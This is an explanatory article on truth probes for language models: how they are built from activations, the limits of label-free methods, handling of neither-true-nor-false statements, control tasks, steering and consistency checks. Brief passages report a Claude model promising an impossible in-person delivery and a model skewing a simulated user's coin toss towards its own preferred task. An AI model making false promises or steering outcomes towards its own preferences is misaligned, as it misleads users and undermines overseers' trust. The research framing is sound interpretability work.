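# Probing language models for consistent knowledge and for fabricated content

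## What the tests ask, and what a probe is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Companies build chat assistants on such models, and people ask them factual questions, so it matters whether an answer comes from something the model learned or is made up. One way to find out is to use a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes while processing a text and predicts some property of that text, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers use probes to test whether a model represents a fact the same way regardless of wording. They also want to tell whether a model is recalling something from training or making it up, even when it is playing a character who would answer wrongly on purpose.

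### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this processing with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "in" picks up information from "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. The model uses the last token's activation at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a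 low one.

The model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. To produce a longer text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

The model's weights are the numbers that govern these computations. Developers set them in training by giving the model the start of a passage, comparing its prediction with the real next token, and adjusting the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. After training on enough text, the weights hold associations such as the one between New Orleans and Louisiana. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, then makes the model conversational. After that, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use, while the activations differ with every text. A fact in an answer can come from the weights or from the text given to the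 model, and readers often can't tell which from the answer alone.

### Why the output is weak evidence

Asking a model a question directly is a poor test of what it knows. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from Claude Haiku 4.5, a chat model from Anthropic. A user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model's reasoning text confirmed the sum, but its reply began by calling it incorrect, then reversed itself two lines later. Someone who read only the first line of the reply would conclude that the model cannot add. Marks et al. think the likely cause is a strong bias towards "No" on yes/no questions about basic arithmetic.

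Outputs also depend on the prompt. If a prompt contains a few question-and-answer pairs that share a pattern, a model will often continue the pattern, so a list of wrong answers can lead it to give another. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this ability as carrying on "in the same vein". The character a model plays also affects its outputs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) observes that the same model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and, when it plays Aristotle, assert the opposite. When it plays Darwin in 1882, it denies all knowledge of DNA.

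*Inside-Out* (2025) measures the gap between what a model represents internally and what it expresses. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge when an internal function ranks candidate answers more accurately than any external function, meaning one that scores answers based on what the model expresses. In all three models tested, the internal score measured more factual knowledge than every external score, with an average relative gap of 40%. The study covers only three models, and the figure depends on treating knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

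An experimenter can encourage people to report their beliefs honestly by paying them according to the Brier score. A forecaster who announces probability x for a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out to be true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out to be false. If the forecaster believes the claim has probability p, the expected payment is p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²]. Its derivative with respect to x is 2(p − x), which is zero only at x = p, so the honest number pays best. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this does not work for a language model, because a model cannot receive the money and it is unclear that the money would mean anything to it. But researchers can read every activation and weight in a model, edit any of them, and rerun the model from exactly the same starting state, which they cannot do with people.

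### What a probe reads

A probe uses that access. It is a separate, much smaller model whose input is an activation, often the one for a statement's last token, rather than the words themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

Most truth probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a coefficient, adds up the products and adds a constant:

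s = w · h + b

A researcher fits the coefficients w and the constant b on statements already known to be true or false, so that true statements get high values of s and false ones get low values. If activations had only two numbers, each statement could be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper. If the true statements gathered on one side and the false ones on the other, the truth direction would be an arrow from the false side to the true side, and a dot's position along the arrow would be its truth score. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the geometry is the same.

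Probes and related decoding methods have recovered other properties from activations, including whether a word is plural and the state of the board in Othello. Truth is harder to isolate because the true and false statements in a training set usually differ in other ways too. A probe can learn correlations specific to one dataset and fail on others. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) tries to reduce this problem. Sturgeon and colleagues rely on truth probes but accept that these may track something related to truth, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text.

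### The model as a producer of characters

A model has to keep track of the people in a story to predict how it continues. Marks and colleagues had a base model (one without fine-tuning) complete a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. Producing this passage requires some representation of what Linda knows and what David wants. From 2022 onwards, several writers made the more general point that a language model can produce a great many characters, and that it is a mistake to identify the model with any one of them.

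Shanahan and colleagues apply this to chatbots. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by starting the conversation with a hidden preamble that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model continues this script, in which the assistant is a character. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer more than to an actor who has studied a role, because the character is not fully fixed in advance and can change as the conversation adds to or overrides the preamble.

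Marks and colleagues extend the view to fine-tuned assistants. On their account, models learn in pre-training to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Many of the characters in the training text are human, which would explain some odd behaviour. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business promised a customer that it would make a delivery by hand, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie, though it could do neither.

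No experiment has established this framework as a finding. Shanahan and colleagues offer a vocabulary, take no position on whether the network explicitly represents its characters, and say it is unclear how well the vocabulary fits fine-tuned models. Marks and colleagues claim no originality and are unsure how complete the account is. They also report a result that is hard to square with a clean split between the model and the Assistant. They wrote a user's message that promised a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails, then let the model finish the user's sentence. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, which changed the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, the fine-tuned model leaned towards the preferred outcome, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. The Assistant's preferences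 seem to have affected what the model wrote as the user.

Probing researchers nonetheless use the framework as a working assumption. Mahadik and Skapars derived directions in activation space from sets of honest and deceptive characters, and from flattering and blunt ones, then trained probes on the coordinates along those directions. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on raw activations. They tested two fairly small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the coordinates could be useful even if the framework is wrong. For truth probing, the framework is mainly useful for distinguishing what a character asserts from what the model represents as true.

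### Where a statement can come from

Suppose a model is playing Darwin in a long chat. A sentence in the character's voice could have any of these origins:

1. Recalled facts about the world. The character explains natural selection, which the model learned about in training.
2. Recalled facts about the character. He mentions his voyage on the *Beagle*.
3. Information in the prompt. The user's instructions mention a visitor from Edinburgh, and the character brings the visitor up.
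4. A detail made up now. The user asks what he had for breakfast, and the model outputs "kippers".
5. An earlier made-up detail, read back from the conversation. Twenty messages later the character complains that the kippers disagreed with him.

Natural selection and the *Beagle* are recalled content, because they depend on associations in the weights. The visitor is contextual content, taken from the model's input. The kippers start out as fabricated content and become contextual content once the model has written them, because attention can then draw on them like anything else in the conversation. The weights also influence what the model invents, so a model trained on many Victorian novels is more likely to produce kippers than tacos. But nothing in the weights supports the specific claim that this man ate kippers this morning.

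The game of twenty questions shows how such a detail comes about. A user asks the model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, without picking an object at the start, and when the user gives up it names some object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start. A model can pick an object at the start if it writes its choice down, for example in a hidden monologue, because the object is then in the text for it to read back.

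Regenerating replies is also a rough test of where an answer came from. Shanahan and colleagues expect made-up answers to vary a good deal in meaning from one sample to the next, and answers based on the weights to stay much the same. But the made-up kippers would also stay the same once they were in the conversation, so a steady answer can come from either training or an earlier fabrication.

Whether a statement is true is a separate question from whether the model recalled it or made it up. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup is wrong if it names France as the reigning champion, even though it is recalling what its weights contain. A model that makes up the birth month of an obscure poet will be right about one time in twelve by chance. Statements such as "David wanted Linda's job" have no real-world truth value because they concern fictional or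 invented things, and are called "neither" statements.

A false line also doesn't show that the model has the fact wrong. Marks and colleagues point out that if a character in a story says water boils at 50°C, the author may have made the character wrong on purpose or may believe it too. The sentence is the same in both cases, and a truth probe is an attempt to tell them apart.

### When a reading counts as a belief

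Some researchers object to saying that language models have beliefs. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans still came to track the truth in at least some domains. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to be called a belief.

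A probe for belief should first be accurate. It should score "Paris is the capital of France" as true, along with other settled facts that the model had every chance to learn. Testing only settled facts is a real limitation, since it excludes "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and most other claims that people would like to probe. High accuracy also doesn't show which property the probe found, because the true statements on a list of settled facts are also the ones that anyone can easily verify online, and the probe may be detecting that instead.

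Coherence requires a probe's scores to be logically consistent. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same scene and should get the same score. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on logical combinations of them, such as the two joined by "and". A researcher can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent probe should not score both as true. Coherence is not a sufficient test on its own, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe would also be nearly coherent.

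Uniformity means that one method of reading a model should work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. This matters because people want to use probes on questions no one has answered yet, and they can do so only if a probe carries over from subjects where the answers are known. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against a strong form of uniformity in the models of 2024.

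The last standard, use, is met if the model draws on the representation when it produces text. Their example is a prompt about leaving the house in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher edits the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to move it towards the false side. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation probably affected its answer. Use is hard to test in general because a model playing a liar has to draw on the truth as much as one playing an honest adviser, yet the two should produce different text.

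Each standard is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open the possibility that no model meets them well. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" more modestly, as shorthand for what truth probes and behavioural tests show, without claiming that the model literally holds beliefs. Experiments on belief in this sense can still be related to the four standards. Rewording or negating a statement tests coherence, switching from geography to arithmetic tests uniformity, and editing activations tests use. The four standards do not include stability over time. Herrmann and Levinstein thought it might be reasonable to expect some of a model's beliefs to stay stable within a conversation, but did not want to require this until probing methods had developed further.

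## Building a truth probe and checking what it measures

The usual method for building a truth probe comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). They wrote sets of simple true and false statements, recorded a model's activations for each one, found a direction in the activations that separated the true from the false, and tested that direction on statements about other subjects. They used the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Meta's open model family. Later researchers kept most of these steps but found that a probe can do well on such tests without measuring truth.

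### Writing the statements

The true and false statements used to train a probe should differ only in truth, so that the probe doesn't learn some other difference. For one dataset, Marks and Tegmark filled in the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". They took cities with more than 500,000 people, left out city-states and names that two cities share, and wrote one true and one false statement for each city. Many large cities are in China, so if they had picked the false countries with equal probability, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have scored well by learning that word. They instead picked each false country with a probability equal to its share of the true statements.

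Other datasets cover Spanish vocabulary ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'") and comparisons between numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine. Marks and Tegmark also joined pairs of city statements with "and". To make the combined statements true half the time, they made each part true independently with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), since 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2.

Likelihood is harder to balance, because true sentences also tend to be probable ones. Among the city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text. For negated city statements, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model rates "France" as the most probable country, which would make the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also collected 10,000 snippets of non-factual text that ended in either the most probable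 next token or the 100th most probable one. A probe trained on these snippets is a useful comparison because it learns likelihood and nothing about truth.

### Choosing a token and a layer

A ten-token statement in a 40-layer model produces 400 activations, and the researcher has to choose which to probe. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the choice with an experiment called patching. Their prompt gave two labelled examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored every activation. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing a single activation with its Toronto counterpart and measuring how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

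The activations that mattered fell into three groups. Those over the city's name probably identify the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer word. The third group lies between them, over the statement's last word and its full stop, where the model seems to gather information about the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark took their probe's input from this middle group, using the full stop at layer 15 for the 13-billion-parameter model. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered whether or not they were true.

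The right token to probe can vary with the type of statement. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, information collected at the full stop for city statements but not for Spanish vocabulary. Many researchers skip patching, fit a probe at every layer and keep the best one. They then need separate sets of statements for choosing the layer and for the final test, or the reported accuracy will be too high.

### Fitting the direction

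Logistic regression is the standard way to fit a probe with labels. It converts the linear score w · h + b into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, the software adjusts w and b to minimise this sum over the training statements:

L = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

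A true statement adds −log p to the sum. This term is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

A difference-of-means probe requires no such search. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺, averages those of the false statements to get μ⁻, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The truth score of a statement is θ · h, where h is the statement's activation minus the average of all activations. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing.

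Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions in the same data. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Truth moves activations along (1, 0), and an unrelated property, such as how formal the sentence is, moves them along (1, 1). True and false statements are equally formal on average, so formality cancels out when one mean is subtracted from the other, and the difference of means points along (1, 0). Logistic regression instead finds a direction near (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels formality in each individual statement and so separates true from false more cleanly. But truth varies along (1, 0), so a researcher who edited activations along (1, −1) would change formality as well.

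Marks and Tegmark prefer to find a direction using the difference of means. When the test statements are the same kind as the training statements, they improve its accuracy with a correction, σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ h), where Σ describes how activations vary within each of the true and false groups. In the example, this correction turns (1, 0) towards (1, −1).

### Testing on other subjects

High accuracy on held-out statements from the same dataset is weak evidence that a probe detects truth, because any shortcut that worked in training will work on them too. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on all the others, including three messier collections from earlier research. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements correctly, whichever fitting method was used, which shared words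 or topics can hardly explain.

Training a probe on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. The names of a city and its country are closely associated both in true statements like "Paris is in France" and in false ones like "Paris is not in France", so a probe trained on both kinds can't rely on that association to identify true statements. Earlier truth probes had trouble with negation, and it remains one of the main tests of a new probe.

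Transfer also improved with model size. The smallest model grouped number comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions. In the largest model, they separated along the same direction. Probes trained on likelihood did well on Spanish vocabulary but worse than chance on some datasets where probable text is often false, so the truth probes detected more than likelihood. Like any test on settled facts, the study cannot separate truth from ease of verification, and it covers only one model family.

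In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why a model trained to predict text would have a truth direction. In training data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that registers whether the text so far is true can predict what follows more accurately. The researchers trained a one-layer toy model on such data. It memorised individual facts within a few steps but only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, and its predictions then improved. They also found supporting evidence in full-sized pretrained models. If this explanation is right, the direction partly reflects what kind of text the model is processing, which matters when a character says false things.

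### Searching for truth without labels

Labels limit a probe to questions people can already answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method designed to work without labels. CCS turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be true, but CCS is not given the correct answer.

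The two texts also differ in their last word, and a probe could simply detect that. To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and the average "No" activation from all the "No" activations. A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each half of the pair a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

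L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalises that. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, the consistency and confidence terms are 0 and 0.01. For 0.5 and 0.5 they are 0 and 0.25, and for 0.9 and 0.9 they are 0.64 and 0.81. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

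They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Across the five models that had not trained on most of the test data, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Its accuracy also varied with the wording of the prompt about half as much as that of direct answers. In one model, UnifiedQA, starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looked like evidence of a signal for truth separate from what the model outputs.

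Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof doesn't establish that training will find such a probe, so the researchers ran experiments on three models with 11 to 70 billion parameters.

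In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS probes would sort film reviews into positive and negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts at random and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen verdict on each review. CCS and two simpler label-free methods predicted Alice's verdict but failed to classify the review itself.

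They then left Alice's verdict out of the text. The prompt said that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives a wrong answer when the topic is a company, and it gave examples of this. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly gave the correct topic.

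Farquhar and colleagues caution against concluding that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. When the prompt contains her verdict, a probe could get the same result by checking whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match. In a fine-tuned model, Alice also had to be much more emphatic to produce a similarly clear effect. But the experiments do show that a label-free probe tends to find whatever is most prominent in the activations. A follow-up paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), traces the problem to the subtraction step, because removing the "Yes"/"No" difference leaves the next most prominent feature, which may not be knowledge.

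Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, which is one reason most truth probes still use labels. One drawback is that labels record what people know rather than what the model has learned.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A linear probe gives every statement a score, including "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago", which names two places that don't exist. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied how probes handle such statements. They built datasets about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, each with 6,900 to 8,500 statements labelled true, false or neither. They tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

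The "neither" statements had to be about things no model could have learned about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took lists of real names, broke each name into overlapping pieces of two or three letters, and counted how often each piece followed another. They sampled new sequences from these counts to get plausible names, such as "Staakess". They generated 500 city names and dropped those that matched an entry in a geographical database. They then searched the web for the rest and dropped any within a letter or two of a real city, which left 219. The same procedure reduced 250 invented countries to 138, and they paired the cities with the countries at random. They invented drugs, diseases and nouns in a similar way.

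A two-way probe has only one axis, and the invented statements landed on it among the confidently true and confidently false ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let the two-way probes abstain with conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of labelled statements to work out which labels are plausible for a new one. It returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If that set held both "true" and "false", or was empty, they counted the answer as "neither". The probes still often labelled invented statements true or false with confidence. They also confidently labelled words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence contained a claim.

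The three-way probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose, sAwMIL, does not assume that the last token holds the answer. For the truth part of the probe, training goes as follows:

1. Put the activations for all the tokens of a statement into one bag. The bag has a label, but its individual tokens do not.
2. Fit a linear classifier that looks for at least one strongly "true" token in each true statement and none in the others.
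3. Relabel the highest-scoring tokens as "true", but only if they fall in the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Label every other token "not true".
4. Fit an ordinary linear classifier to these token labels.

They repeat this for "false" and for "neither", convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and apply conformal prediction.

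sAwMIL beat the two-way probes within each subject and when it moved to a new one. A simpler three-way probe on the last token did about as well there, but lost accuracy when it had to score whole sentences. The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites. On a measure that equals 1 if both lie on a single axis and 2 if they are fully distinct, sAwMIL's directions averaged 1.93. That is evidence against one true-to-false axis, at least in models of this size.

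The "neither" result is harder to interpret because every neither statement contains two invented names and every other statement contains real ones, so a probe could do well by detecting unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for things a model doesn't know. A novel's claims about its heroine, or claims about a real town too obscure to appear in the training data, might produce quite different activations.

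### Putting truth scores on a common scale

A raw truth score has no natural unit. It depends on the model, the layer and the fitting method, so a rise of 0.25 could be large for one probe and trivial for another. Researchers can rescale it using statements whose truth they know:

calibrated score = (z − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

Here z is the raw score, m_F is the average score of known false statements, and m_T is the average score of known true ones. For example, suppose m_F = −2, m_T = 3, and an intervention raises one statement's score from −1 to −0.75. Its calibrated score rises from (−1 + 2)/5 = 0.20 to (−0.75 + 2)/5 = 0.25. The calibrated lift is 0.05, which is a twentieth of the distance between m_F and m_T.

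A calibrated score of 0.25 doesn't mean the model gives the statement a 25% chance of being true. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and applying the sigmoid in logistic regression doesn't turn them into trustworthy probabilities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that a middling score could mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe can't separate true from false statements in that region. The averages should come from statements similar to the one being tested, because a change of subject or format can shift all the scores.

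### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, and a flexible enough one can learn a pattern that owes little to the model under study. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes predicted grammatical properties such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. For the control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might become a preposition everywhere it occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The labels follow no grammar, so the probe can only learn them by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

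selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A hypothetical probe that gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. A probe that gets 93% and 60% has a selectivity of 33 points and is better evidence. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech, which is one argument for keeping truth probes linear.

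The control-task check assumes that activations hold nothing that helps with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption. Its probing method reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. An activation usually identifies its word, and a probe needs little else to learn a control task that assigns labels to words.

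A control therefore has to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model reach the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, so that only position still predicts the label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. A similar control for a truth probe on city statements could shuffle the labels among statements that name the same country.

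A probe for widely believed claims could be highly selective, so high selectivity doesn't establish that a truth probe measures truth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore sets too low a standard for truth probes when it takes high selectivity to show that a model genuinely encodes the probed property.

### Whether the model uses what the probe detects

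An activation can contain information that doesn't affect what the model does next, because later layers may not use it. A probe will still detect this information if a linear formula can extract it. Researchers therefore test whether the model uses the information by editing activations along the probe's direction, as in the umbrella example. Adding a direction to an activation is called steering.

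In the early and influential paper *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues used labelled question-and-answer pairs to find attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) whose activations differed between true and false answers. They then shifted those activations in the "true" direction while the model wrote its reply. They aimed to make LLaMA and two chat models derived from it more truthful without changing their weights.

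Marks and Tegmark used steering to compare probes. Their prompt showed two Spanish vocabulary statements with the labels "FALSE" and "TRUE", followed by a third for the model to label. They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as far as that probe could tell, and added it to the activations of false statements. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect is

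(D for edited false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that the edit did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels real true ones. The reverse test subtracts the direction from true statements. These are some of the results:

| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
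|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

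In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means had a far larger effect than logistic regression. The two classified Spanish vocabulary about equally well, so accuracy alone would not have shown which had the larger effect. None of the training sets in the table contained Spanish vocabulary, which means the directions carried over to a new subject.

The last row calls for caution because a direction built only from likely and unlikely text moved the answers a long way, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish vocabulary set, so this test can't separate them well. The test also uses one short prompt, and the effect of steering can reverse as a conversation goes on.

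Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a test for side effects. They stopped a sentence at "The city of Riga is in", moved the activation there forwards or backwards along a truth direction, and measured the change in the probability of "Latvia" and of a random continuation of the same length. An edit that changes both equally has only disturbed the model in general, so they measured the effect as how much more the edit changes the correct continuation. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for the difference of means, the weakest of the four directions they tested.

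This ranking and Marks and Tegmark's come from different models and tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. In one task, the model judges a finished statement, and in the other, it completes an unfinished one. A direction can matter much less for producing claims than for judging them.

Deleting a direction tests something different from pushing along it. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated the two tests in a 36-layer Qwen model. They asked it questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?", which it has to answer from its weights. For a pair of countries such as Kenya and China, they took the difference between the activations at the end of the two questions and removed the part that tracked the continent. This left a direction representing which country the question is about. The same test also applies to a truth direction.

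Let r be this direction, scaled to length 1, and let α be how far an activation h lies from the pair's midpoint along r. Deletion replaces h with h − αr, moving the activation to the midpoint. Reversal replaces h with h − 2αr, moving it to the other country's side. Any edit of that size might disrupt the model's output, so Wei and colleagues also made eight random edits of the same length and subtracted the largest average effect among them from the measured effect.

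They fitted the directions on one wording of the question and tested them on two others, using 24 new pairs of countries and 96 questions. The direction identified the right country on every question at every layer. Deleting or reversing it affected the answers more than the random edits did, but only at layers 28 to 36. A probe at any of the first 27 layers would therefore have been perfectly accurate, even though removing the information it measured had no detectable effect on the answer.

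At layer 32, where the effects peaked, deleting the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct continent by 2.4 units of log probability beyond the random edits, and reversing it reduced the preference by 7.2. But the model still preferred the correct continent on all 96 questions after deletion, and reversal changed its preference on only 15. Replacing the entire activation with the other country's changed all 96. Wei and colleagues also found that reversal clearly shifted how closely the final layer matched the correct continent, but their estimate for deletion was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can steer the model, but not that retrieving the fact depends on it.

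Deletion gave a firmer result for the continent itself. In related questions that named two countries and asked about one, Wei and colleagues removed the part of the activation that tracked the continent. From layer 27 onwards in Qwen, layer 14 in a Llama model and layer 18 in a Gemma model, this damaged the answers more than random edits did. Pushing that part from Africa towards Asia also moved answers from "African" towards "Asian", although they had fitted it only on questions that asked for the noun. When the prompt assigned each continent a nonsense word such as "dax" and asked for that instead, the edit worked on only one of the 11 such codes that the models could use correctly beforehand.

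## Checking that readings agree across wording, negation and subject

A truth probe can sort held-out statements almost perfectly and still give different readings for two sentences that mean the same thing. Researchers first looked for this kind of inconsistency in what models write. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues released ParaRel, a dataset for testing whether a model's answers agree when prompts for the same fact are worded differently. Researchers can run similar tests on activations by changing a statement in a way that has a known effect on its truth and checking whether the truth score changes to match. The table gives an example of each check.

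| Check | First text | Second text | Consistent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Paris is in France. | France is the country that contains Paris. | Both true |
| Negation | Paris is in France. | Paris is not in France. | True, then false |
| Conjunction and disjunction | Paris is in France. Dortmund is in Poland. | The same two claims joined by "and", then by "or" | False for "and", true for "or" |
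| Question against statement | Paris is in France. | Is Paris in France? Yes. | Both true |
| Change of subject | Paris is in France. | 37 + 15 = 52. | Both true |
| Added premise | Paris is in France. | Bark protects a tree. Paris is in France. | No change, because the premise is irrelevant |

Most studies report a separate AUROC for each form of a statement, which can hide disagreement between the forms. If a probe scores every negated statement three units too low, true negated statements still rank above false ones, so the AUROC is perfect. But a cut-off fitted on ordinary statements would label many true negated ones false. Comparing each statement with its negation reveals the error, because their calibrated scores should add up to about 1.

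### Two explanations for a failure

When a probe trained on one form of statement fails on another, the model may represent truth differently in the two forms. Or the model may be consistent, and the probe may have learned a surface feature that correlates with truth only in the training set. Two further probes help distinguish these explanations.

The first check is to train and test a new probe on the second form alone. If it fails too, that kind of probe can't separate true from false sentences of that form at that layer and token, however it is trained. If it succeeds, the information is there and the original probe missed it.

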